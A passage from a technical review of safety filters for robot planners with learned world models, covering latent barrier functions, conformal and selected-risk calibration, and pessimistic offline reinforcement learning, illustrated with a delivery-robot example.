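A planner exploits a mislabelled state only if passing through it improves the predicted return. The backup policy maximizes the safety value, so an overrated state can attract it even when going there doesn't help the task. The policy also retains the mistake after training and can repeat it whenever the robot gets into a similar position.

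Wrongly labelling safe states as unsafe can also cause accidents, because the policy may then fail to find the way out of danger. Kim and colleagues tested 16-step predictions in a task where a robot had to lift a pan before the wax overheated. The camera-only model wrongly predicted safety in 1.8% of cases, about as often as the model with a thermal camera (2.0%). But it wrongly predicted a violation in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the thermal-camera model. In one example, it predicted overheating while the arm was lifting the pan away. This may help explain why the camera-only filter usually failed to lift the pan, since a policy has little reason to lift it if lifting looks as dangerous as waiting. Mootz and colleagues note that a better value function, like a better classifier, cannot separate states that share a latent.

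### Underestimated costs in constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning has a similar problem with the sign reversed. An agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour, below a limit. When the agent exceeds the limit, it looks for actions with a low estimated future cost. The lowest estimate tends to be too low even if the errors average zero, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

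Each update to a state's estimated cost uses the estimate for the next state, so an underestimate spreads to earlier states. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates of two existing methods with average costs over 1,000 simulated episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training.

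Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states that the agent recently visited and adds an extra cost near them. For a state $s$, the extra cost is

$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{m\in N(s)}\frac{\xi}{\|f(s)-f(m)\|^2+\xi}}$$

where $N(s)$ contains the ten nearest remembered states, $f$ compresses each state and $\xi$ is 0.001. A nearly identical unsafe state adds about 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The method increases the weight of this extra cost when the estimates are below the costs observed in recent episodes, and reduces it when they are above.

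Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four simulated navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. It reduced violations while earning similar or higher rewards than the methods that respected the limit. Adding a fixed cost everywhere worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Using the higher of two separately learned cost estimates reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

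MICE gets its true costs from the environment. A latent safety filter trains on imagined states with learned labels, so a memory filled during that training would leave out the failures that the classifier misses. A memory of real failures could work better, and Gao and colleagues suggest building one from existing data when unsafe states are hard to collect. For the delivery robot, a few recorded falls could lower the safety value of similar latents, even if the classifier scored those latents as safe.

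### Smoother margins and latent control barrier functions

The filter has another weakness in how it intervenes. It hands control to a backup policy that ignores the task, so the robot may stay safe but get nothing done. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections by limiting how fast the safety value may fall. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, choose the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

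$$Q(z,a)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \alpha\,\bigl(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}})-\epsilon\bigr)$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the safety value of taking action $a$ in state $z$, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the backup action, $\epsilon$ is a small buffer and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene earlier.

This requires a value function that can distinguish safer actions from riskier ones well before a failure. An ordinary classifier does not provide that, because its score jumps at the edge of the failure set and is nearly flat elsewhere. The researchers prove that the steepness of the value function, $L_V$, is limited by the steepness of the margin function, $L_\ell$:

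$$L_V\le L_\ell\,\max\Bigl\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Bigr\}$$

Here $L_f$ limits how fast the dynamics can drive two nearby states apart, and the result requires $\gamma L_f<1$. The bound guarantees that a smooth margin function gives a smooth value function, but it does not prove that a steep margin function always gives a steep one.

To get a smooth margin function from the same safe and unsafe labels, they change the loss to

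$$\lambda_1\bigl(\mathbb E_{\text{fail}}[\ell(z)]-\mathbb E_{\text{safe}}[\ell(z)]\bigr)+\lambda_2\,\mathbb E\bigl[(\|\nabla\ell(\hat z)\|-g)^2\bigr]+\lambda_3 L_{\text{sign}}$$

The first term pushes safe scores above unsafe ones. The second keeps the slope close to a chosen value $g$ at points $\hat z$ on straight lines between safe and failed latents. The third penalizes scores with the wrong sign, which keeps the boundary at zero. The researchers also change the value function's training, taking half of the data from the backup policy and half from the task policy, so that it learns to evaluate the actions it will have to check.

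In a simulated car task, the new loss cut the largest one-step change in the margin by 86%, with similar classification accuracy. On the physical bag task, each method had 60 trials from three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Safe, but bag not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, ordinary margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
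| Barrier function, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the improvement is in completed tasks. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%.

A smoother margin function may also limit isolated labelling errors. If its slope never exceeds $g$, a latent at distance $d$ from a failure with margin $-m$ can score at most $-m+gd$. A false-safe state close to recorded failures is then less likely to get a high score. However, the loss encourages this slope limit without guaranteeing it, and the limit does not help far from recorded failures.

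The barrier function also reintroduces a search, because its filter can compare 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds, whereas the switching filter checks only the proposed action. When a proposal is dangerous, the barrier filter chooses the closest permitted action, so it tends to select actions near the safety boundary, where small errors matter most. In a separate test with an unsafe lifting motion, a version of the filter whose value function had not been trained on the task policy's actions moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

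### Adjusting the safety value during operation

All these filters keep the same value function after training, even if the world model's predictions turn out to be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, adjust the safety value to the prediction errors that the robot observes. After each action, their method measures the distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the actual image. It uses recent distances to set a radius $r$ around the next prediction and takes the lowest safety value within it:

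$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le r_{t+1}}V(z)$$

The backup policy takes over when $\bar V$ is too low. The radius is a quantile of past errors, chosen so that about 20% of errors exceed it. The method raises the quantile level by 4 percentage points after each error outside the radius and lowers it by 1 point after each error inside the radius. A maximum radius, set from earlier trajectories, keeps the search from reaching latents too far from the prediction. The filter starts at this maximum because it has no past errors to use yet.

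The researchers first tested a simulated car in a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle that it hit under the other filters. One of those filters, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), adjusts its switching threshold by checking whether the value function matches its training target. On the slippery surface, the value function and the target came from the same wrong model, so they could match while the car was heading for a collision.

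Cao and Bansal used a physical robot arm to replay recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They made 480 runs, with 20 failed and 20 successful recordings for each of four filters in each of three conditions. When the throw was unusually forceful, their filter still prevented many failures, while the original latent safety filter and the adaptive threshold prevented few. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. Its search over latents raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for the robot's 15 decisions per second.

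The method also has a statistical guarantee, which limits prediction errors but not accidents. With the settings for a simulated arm, there is a 95% probability that the share of steps with an error outside the radius is at most $0.3+17/T$ in an episode of $T$ steps. In a 100-step episode, that allows errors outside the radius on up to 47% of steps. The guarantee assumes that new trajectories resemble those used to set the maximum radius, which may be false once the filter starts changing the robot's actions.

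Prediction errors do not reveal every false-safe label. If the world model correctly predicts a wheel over the edge and the classifier labels that state safe, the predicted and observed latents match and the radius stays small. Taking the minimum value within that radius then helps only if the value function gives a low score to some latent inside it.

The error also shows up only after the system acts. The slippery car still had room to turn at that point, but the delivery robot's first large prediction error might come when it brakes on the ramp and starts to slide. By then it will have crossed a dry yard where the predictions were accurate, so the radius has probably shrunk, making the filter less cautious than when the robot set out. A short braking test at the top of the ramp could reveal the ice while the robot can still stop.

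## Calibrating the label on the plans the planner returns

A fixed buffer around hazards is a guess about how large the classifier's errors are. Conformal calibration instead measures the errors on held-out examples and sets a threshold that keeps the error rate on similar new examples below a chosen level. But the plans a search returns are not similar to the held-out examples, so the guarantee can fail completely for them. A guarantee that covers them has to be calibrated on plans the planner has returned.

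### Conformal calibration

Suppose an engineer has 19 images of the delivery robot in unsafe positions, none of them used in training. The classifier gives most of them negative margins but gives a few positive ones, the highest being 0.3. The engineer now accepts a state only if its margin exceeds 0.3 instead of zero. If a new unsafe image comes from the same source as the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest margin, so the new one passes with probability 1/20.

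With $n$ held-out unsafe examples and a target error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th highest margin. This rank must be at least one, so a 1% error rate needs at least 99 unsafe examples and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one usually needs a higher threshold, which rejects more safe states. The 5% error rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 19 examples can give a threshold that is too low.

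Calibration does depend on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 20 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but successive steps of one trajectory generally are not. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole trajectories and assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the old ones.

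A returned plan breaks the calibration's exchangeability assumption because the planner chose it using the same score that the threshold applies to. The calibration limits how often a random unsafe state passes, say to 5%, but any unsafe plan that the planner returns has already passed. The task can also draw the search to places where the classifier happens to be wrong. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) calibrates one-step predictions and uses them to plan around obstacles, but makes no theoretical claim about safety over several steps, because the inputs that arise during planning may not be exchangeable with the calibration data.

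### Perfect coverage and any selected risk

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, studied this problem for industrial designs. Their true constraint is $h(x)\le 0$, so negative values are good, unlike with a safety margin. An optimizer cannot evaluate $h$ quickly, so it uses a learned approximation $\hat h$ plus a conformal margin $\hat q$. The margin comes from the errors $h-\hat h$ at random calibration points, and guarantees coverage:

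$$\Pr\bigl(h(X)\le\hat h(X)+\hat q\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\qquad\text{for a new random point } X$$

For an objective $c$ drawn from a distribution $Q$, the optimizer returns the decision $x^*(c)$ with the lowest cost among those with $\hat h(x)+\hat q\le 0$. In this notation, the selected risk is

$$R=\Pr_{c\sim Q}\bigl(h(x^*(c))>0\bigr)$$

A small example shows that coverage does not limit this risk at all. A decision is a point $(u,v)$ in the unit square, where $v$ is the delivery robot's speed and $u$ is how close it drives to the open edge of the ramp. The true constraint is $u+v\le 1$, so the robot may go near the edge only if it goes slowly. The learned constraint is only $v\le 1$, which doesn't account for how close the robot is to the edge.

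The error of the learned constraint is then $u$. At random points it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a margin of about 0.9 covers the error at 90% of them. With that margin, the learned constraint becomes $v\le 0.1$.

Now suppose the optimizer minimizes $\beta u-v$. Every task rewards speed, so the optimizer always chooses $v=0.1$. If $\beta$ is positive, it also chooses $u=0$, a safe decision far from the edge. If $\beta$ is negative, it chooses $u=1$, and $u+v=1.1$ breaks the true constraint. The selected risk is therefore the share of tasks with a negative $\beta$, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

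Stricter calibration makes the violations smaller but no less frequent. A margin of 0.99 covers 99% of random points and limits the speed to 0.01, but the optimizer still goes to $u=1$, where the sum is 1.01. The problem also occurs when the learned constraint is not always too lenient. The best least-squares fit that ignores $u$ is $\hat h=v-\tfrac12$, which is too strict half the time. Its margin is about 0.4, so the speed limit is again 0.1 and the optimizer returns the same two points.

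### Why reweighting fails at the boundary

When new examples come from a different mix than the calibration data, the standard correction is to reweight the calibration examples. If steep paths make up 10% of the calibration data but 30% of the robot's plans, each steep calibration example counts three times as much. In general, an example's weight is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one.

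This works only if every plan the planner returns could have appeared in the calibration data. When the constraint binds, the optimizer returns a decision exactly on the boundary $\hat h(x)+\hat q=0$, as argued earlier. In the unit square, that boundary is the line $v=0.1$, which has no area, so a random point has probability zero of landing on it, and computing the weight would require dividing by zero.

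Thind and colleagues prove this for any learned constraint whose errors have a continuous distribution. Different margins give boundaries that do not overlap, so at most countably many of those boundaries can have positive probability. The margin is one of the calibration errors, which are continuously distributed, so with probability one it gives a boundary that has probability zero. Reweighting fails even if the constraint is binding for only some of the objectives. In their certification experiments, the constraint was binding for 64% of returned decisions on one chemical process and 70% on the other.

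A sampling planner usually stops slightly short of the boundary, so the weights may exist for its plans. But calculating them would require the probability that the whole search returns each plan, and the few calibration examples near the boundary would probably get almost all the weight.

### What the margin covered in practice

The experiments used three simulated systems. A methane reactor had to produce enough benzene, the Williams–Otto plant had to reach a minimum product flow, and a water network modelled on Hanoi's had to maintain the pressure at every junction. Each decision sets five or eight quantities, such as temperatures and pipe diameters, and a simulator checks the true constraint. These systems are not world models, because they involve no images, latent states or sequences of actions.

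For each system, the researchers solved 200 problems with each of five random seeds, with and without a 90% conformal margin. The margin covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of random inputs, as intended. It made almost no difference to the returned decisions:

| System | Violations without a margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
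| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In 6 of the 15 runs, the margin even led to slightly more violations. The effect was probably small partly because the learned constraints were already cautious. The researchers had fitted them to overestimate the true constraint at most training points, which left little for the margin to add, and in two runs the margin was negative. Even so, a third to a half of the returned decisions had violated the true constraint.

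To isolate the effect of selection, a second experiment on the two chemical processes compared the coverage of random inputs, returned decisions, and random inputs as close to the boundary as the returned decisions. If coverage fell only because the classifier is worse near the boundary, the last two groups would have similar coverage. Over 30 runs, the margin covered 89.5% to 99.0% of random inputs. Coverage of the returned decisions was below 90% in 26 runs and as low as 17%. In almost every run, it was 12 to 70 percentage points lower than coverage of the matched boundary points. Most of the loss in coverage therefore came from the optimizer's choice among points near the boundary.

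Adding a penalty to weaken the optimizer's preference for those points restored coverage. The penalty pulled each solution towards a fixed point that satisfied the constraint, and at the largest penalty weights, coverage reached 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

On the methane reactor, a 99% margin covered every returned decision with one type of learned constraint, but the objective was 20% to 26% worse than with the 90% margin. With a neural network, coverage was still 3 to 23 points below 99%.

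### Selected-Risk Calibration

The remedy is to treat a whole optimization problem as one example, instead of a single point. If an engineer draws new problems at random, solves each with the same procedure and checks the answers, the results are independent trials. The share of violations then estimates the selected risk directly. Selected-Risk Calibration turns this into a test that a safety margin must pass before use:

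1. Choose a few shapes for the margin and a target cost, meaning how much of the objective to give up for safety. The experiments used five shapes, from a constant margin to one proportional to a network's estimate of the local error.
2. Adjust the size of each margin on 100 problems until its average cost is within 1% of the target.
3. Solve 300 new problems with each margin, check the decisions in the simulator, and keep the shape with the fewest violations.
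4. Fix that margin, solve another 300 new problems with it, and count the violations. A problem for which the solver finds no solution also counts.
5. Certify the margin if the count is low enough. Otherwise, reject it.

Step 4 needs new problems because the chosen shape may have had few violations by luck. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes the same difficulty when someone picks a setting after seeing the calibration results, and likewise restores the guarantee by splitting the data.

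If $N$ of the $n$ problems end in a violation, the test statistic is the largest risk that is still compatible with so few:

$$\bar U=\sup\bigl\{r:\ \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,r)\le N)\ge\varepsilon\bigr\}$$

A margin passes if $\bar U$ is at most the target risk of 12%. The researchers tested 40 margins and wanted at most a 5% chance of certifying any bad one, so they set $\varepsilon=0.05/40$. With 300 problems, a margin passes if it has at most 19 violations. A margin with a true risk of 12% would average 36 violations.

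The method certified 28 of the 40 margins. The researchers tested 30 of the 40 margins on 200 more problems each. Of these, the 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, while the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. When the researchers repeated the certification on new problems, 39 of the 40 decisions stayed the same.

In a separate comparison, the researchers tested whether learning from returned decisions also produces a better margin. They fitted a correction to errors at random inputs, at returned decisions and near the boundary, then compared it with other methods at equal budgets, without the certification step. The table gives the violation rates at the largest of three budgets. C-MICL is an existing method that uses a larger conformal margin where its predicted error is larger.

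| Method | Methane | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL, retrained with the same additional points | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Vote among five learned constraints | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Correction fitted at returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |

Across all budgets, the correction had no more violations than its rivals in 57 of 62 comparisons. Results from the retrained version of C-MICL suggest that the additional points account for much of the gain on methane but little of it on Hanoi. At the smallest budget, the correction still had violations in 42% of methane problems, so a separate test is needed before use.

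### What transfers to a planner

The coverage figures apply only to these three systems, so we can't infer from them how often a robot's planner would fail. The certificate's proof requires only a fixed procedure, random problems and a way to check each result, so an engineer could also apply the certificate to a planner with a world model. Each problem would be a starting position and a delivery task. The planner would return a plan, and a simulator would determine whether executing it causes an accident. If the robot replans as it goes, each trial would have to be a whole delivery, because earlier plans affect which situations the robot faces later.

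The number of problems needed depends on the risk target, and 12% would be far too high for falls from a ramp. An engineer who tests a single margin and sees no violations needs 299 problems to certify a risk below 1% with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to certify a risk below 0.1%. In the original experiments, each target cost already required 1,800 simulator checks: 1,500 to choose the shape and 300 to certify it.

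The certificate also depends on everything that affects the returned plan. Thind and colleagues ran their solver from 500 starting points per problem in the certification study, and note that changing this number would require a new certificate. The same applies to a planner's search budget, so a certificate obtained with 300 candidates per round would not cover a search with 3,000.

A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the risk, by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. If icy mornings go from 1% to 10% of all deliveries and everything else stays the same, the certified risk could be too low by up to 9 percentage points.

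Nath and colleagues applied conformal calibration to a planner with a latent world model, but they calibrated it on data other than the plans it returned. They set the classifier's threshold using held-out images of violations and used held-out transitions to estimate how far off predictions might be. The planner then had to keep the whole range of possible latents safe, not only the predicted one. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, 94% of runs stayed within the limit, compared with 31% without the allowance for prediction errors. The guarantee assumes that errors during planned motion are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, which came from varied, randomized rollouts. The results are consistent with that assumption but do not test it.

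### Freezing the whole driving pipeline

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, include the selection step in the calibration. Their system predicts how nearby road users will move, generates 15 candidate trajectories for a car and selects one. Chang and Ahmed fixed every part of this process before looking at any calibration results. For each recorded driving session, they then measured how much the system had overestimated the clearance of the trajectory it selected.

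The conformal correction is a high quantile of these overestimates. With 150 calibration sessions and a 10% error rate, it is the 136th smallest overestimate. The system subtracts it from the predicted clearance of each new selected trajectory and certifies the trajectory if the result is not negative. The calibration trajectories and the new trajectories are exchangeable as long as the driving sessions are, because the same rule selected them all.

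On 150 other sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, the actual clearance was at least as large as the corrected one in 93.3% to 96.7% of cases. When the system used a single predicted future, the correction was 1.43 m and 68.7% of trajectories received a certificate. When it instead averaged the clearance over the worst 10% or 30% of sampled futures, the correction shrank to 0.03 m and 87.3% received one. False certificates were rare, with one among the 150 sessions when the system used a single prediction and three when it averaged over the worst futures.

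The guarantee is that at most 10% of trajectories are both certified and too close to another road user. That is weaker than a limit on how often certificates are wrong. If the system certified only 20% of trajectories, half of those certificates could be false without breaking the guarantee. The result also depends on where people drive. When the correction for the single prediction was calibrated separately for each city, it was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore.

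These tests compared each selected trajectory with recorded traffic, which cannot react to the car. The researchers also ran a version in a simulator where the car repeatedly replanned, but they used an uncalibrated threshold and claim no guarantee for that version. To claim one, they would first have to calibrate the threshold on complete drives.

Another approach avoids the dependence on one planner by bounding the largest error over all plans that the model considers acceptable. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, define one score per planning problem:

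$$R(\mathcal M)=\sup_{u\in\mathcal U(\mathcal M)}\ \max_t\ \|x_t-\hat x_t\|$$

Here $\mathcal U(\mathcal M)$ contains every action sequence that solves problem $\mathcal M$ in the model, and $x_t$ and $\hat x_t$ are the true and predicted states. A conformal bound on this score holds for whichever plan a planner chooses, and the planner uses it as the width of a buffer around obstacles. The exact score usually can't be computed, so the researchers approximated it with 10 plans for each of 100 problems. This reintroduces the selection problem, because a planner may return a plan with a larger error than any of those ten. The approximation still worked well in simulation. With a 90% target, every plan returned for a simulated quadrotor succeeded, compared with about 55% without the buffer, though the planner found plans for fewer problems with the buffer.

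### Limiting how far a policy may move

Prinster and colleagues use the reweighting that fails for an exact optimizer, and make it work by controlling how the system chooses its actions. Conformal Policy Control starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose risk is already acceptable, and an optimized policy $\pi$ whose risk nobody knows. Both choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method combines them as

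$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\bigl\{\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr\}$$

Suppose the delivery robot's safe policy takes the ramp on 1% of trips and the optimized policy takes it on 90%. The combined policy then takes the ramp on about 1% of trips with $\beta=0.1$, 9% with $\beta=1$, and 33% with $\beta=5$.

To choose $\beta$, the method reweights past trips made under the safe policy to estimate the risk of each combined policy. It starts with a small $\beta$ and increases it until the estimate would exceed the permitted risk $\alpha$:

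$$\sum_i w_i^{(\beta)}\,l_i\;+\;w_{\max}^{(\beta)}\,B\ \le\ \alpha$$

Here $l_i$ is the loss on past trip $i$, such as 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, and $w_i^{(\beta)}$ is its weight. The last term treats the next trip as if it had the largest possible loss $B$ and the largest possible weight. If the safe policy rarely took the ramp, each trip that did take it gets a large weight, and the last term keeps the new policy close to the safe one.

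The expected loss is then at most $\alpha$ plus a term that depends on how much a single calibration record can change $\beta$. The guarantee requires each policy to give some probability to every action the others might take. A planner that always returns its best plan does not meet this condition. The exact weights also take too much computation, so the researchers approximated them.

The experiments covered choosing training data and designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, but not robots. The method kept violations at the 20% target when choosing data for three prediction tasks. In the sequence task, over 80% of proposals soon became infeasible without control. Moderate limits slightly improved the final designs, probably because fewer evaluations went to infeasible sequences.

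The method is better suited to a policy network that samples its actions than to a search. For a planner using the cross-entropy method, an engineer would need the probability that the entire search returns a given plan. The method also assumes that the situations stay the same, and it limits the risk only on average over them.

### The price in refused safe actions

Any threshold strict enough to stop dangerous actions also stops some safe ones. How many safe actions it stops depends largely on what the latent contains. Kim and colleagues found that calibration made their robot arm safer but also more cautious. Mootz and colleagues use labeled recordings of transitions to measure how cautious a safety filter must be when it relies on a given latent.

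The latents are first divided into clusters and the actions into bins. A cell is one combination of a cluster and a bin, so it groups similar actions taken in similar situations. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell contains at least one hazard, meaning a transition from which the backup policy can no longer prevent a failure.

Suppose the delivery robot's records fall into three cells. One has 500 safe transitions and no hazards, another has 300 safe transitions and 2 hazards, and the last has 200 safe transitions and 40 hazards. Of the 1,000 safe transitions, 500 share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 50%. A cell's safe transitions count toward the overlap whether the cell has 2 hazards or 40.

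The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse if it is to accept none of the recorded hazards. To prove this, let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards. Such a filter must refuse every cell with $b_j\ge1$, because accepting the cell would accept its hazards. It therefore refuses at least

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

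of the safe transitions, which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum, so no larger bound is possible.

The value depends on cell size. It is 100% if there is only one cell and at least one hazard, and zero if every transition has its own cell. It is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it does not limit a classifier that can make different decisions within a cell.

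### Three encoder designs in a maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal. Each episode has a block somewhere in the maze. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two camera images, and only the images show the block. An action is a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block while moving or during the braking that follows. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, in which 16.8% of transitions were hazards.

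The simplest design trains a classifier on the latent of a world model trained without safety labels. A second adds the labels to the world model's own training, so the planner and the filter share one latent. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for the filter on the labels alone. Each filter uses a conformal threshold that should accept at most 2% of hazards.

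| | World model's latent | Latent trained jointly with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
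| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, so the calibration worked on data similar to the calibration data. The filter with the separate encoder did this with about half as many refusals as the other two. It also let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter. Without a filter, 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The filters with the other two encoders stopped the planner before it reached most goals.

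The third row shows that the filter on the world model's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. It still met its 2% target overall because it caught nearly all the other hazards. To find out why it missed these, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. The filter distinguished none of the pairs, although the camera images showed the block. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The jointly trained latent separated 10% of the pairs, and the separate encoder separated 86%. For a rare hazard such as ice, an engineer would need to measure the error rate on that hazard alone.

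A stricter threshold sharply increases the share of safe actions the filters refuse. If the filters may accept only 0.2% of hazards, those using the world model's latent and the jointly trained latent refuse about two thirds of safe actions, and the one with the separate encoder refuses 28%. If they may accept 20% of hazards, all three refuse about 4% of safe actions, so a better encoder matters most when the safety requirement is strict. These figures come from one maze and one world model, and better classifiers might refuse fewer safe actions on any of the latents.

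The 2% limit depends on new hazards being exchangeable with the calibration hazards, which arose from random actions. A planner instead proposes actions that its world model favours. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the limit to such actions for future work.

An engineer could calibrate the threshold on hazards that the planner proposes in a simulator. But the new threshold would change which actions the filter allows, and therefore the situations in which the planner makes its next proposals. The engineer would then have to hold the threshold constant and test the complete system on new episodes, as Selected-Risk Calibration does with new problems.

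## Treating uncertain predictions as unsafe

Calibrating a safety threshold requires recorded examples of the hazard, which may not exist. Pessimistic labelling instead marks a state or transition as unsafe unless the model predicts with confidence that it is safe. The delivery robot would then avoid a ramp in a condition that its data do not cover, even if the world model predicts a smooth descent. This method requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and a planner can exploit errors in that estimate too.

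### Halt states and reward penalties

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without further trials. If the policy learns inside a model fitted to those recordings, it can reach situations where the model is wrong, and no new data will correct the model. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true one. In the paper's pessimistic model, every unknown pair leads to a halt state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a penalty at every step.

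An unknown shortcut then cannot look profitable. If the distribution of starting states is known and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, any policy's true value $J$ is related to its value $\hat J$ in the pessimistic model by

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

This guarantee is useful only if the model is very accurate. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, values lie between −100 and 100, and an $\alpha$ of 1% allows a gap of 198, nearly the full range. To keep the gap below 10, $\alpha$ must be about 0.05%.

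Nobody can compute the true distance, so Kidambi and colleagues trained an ensemble of four networks, each with different starting weights and a different ordering of the training data. The predictions of such networks tend to be similar where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. They treated a pair as unknown if any two predictions differed by more than a tuned threshold. The method matched or beat the best published result in 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robot and dataset. Without the halt state, performance on three of the four robots could collapse after a few hundred policy updates, a sign of model exploitation.

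Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model is a lower bound on its real return. For $u$, Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. On a task where a simulated cheetah had to jump although the recordings only showed it running, the penalty raised the average return from 2,971 to 4,017. But on one hopping dataset, the penalized policy scored 24, compared with 56 without the penalty and 112 for simple imitation of the recordings.

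A penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar ground, which Yu and colleagues consider an advantage over halting. For safety it can be a weakness, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose the ramp saves the delivery robot 30 points and crossing it takes four uncertain steps, each with a penalty of 5. The robot still gains 10 points by taking the ramp. A halt state with a large enough penalty would make it go round instead.

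### Inflating the predicted cost

A safety constraint can use the same uncertainty without letting reward pay for it. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the penalty to the predicted cost and keep the limit on cost fixed. Their method, CAP, requires

$$\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat T}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\bigl(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]\ \le\ C$$

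where $c$ is the cost of a step, $C$ the limit, $\hat T$ the learned dynamics and $\beta$ a bound on the scale of future costs.

This works because a trip that follows the model for $t$ steps and then reality differs in only one step from a trip that follows the model for $t+1$ steps and then reality. Their expected costs therefore differ by at most $\gamma^{t+1}\beta$ times the model's expected error at that step. Adding these differences over all $t$ bounds the gap in expected cost between the real trip and the fully imagined one. If $u$ is at least as large as the model's error, the real cost is at most the predicted cost plus the penalties.

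This condition must hold for every state and action. If it fails for a few, an optimizer can choose a policy that visits exactly those.

Ma and colleagues prove that a suitable $u$ exists when the numbers of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$ are finite. If the data contain $n$ examples of an action in a state, they set

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

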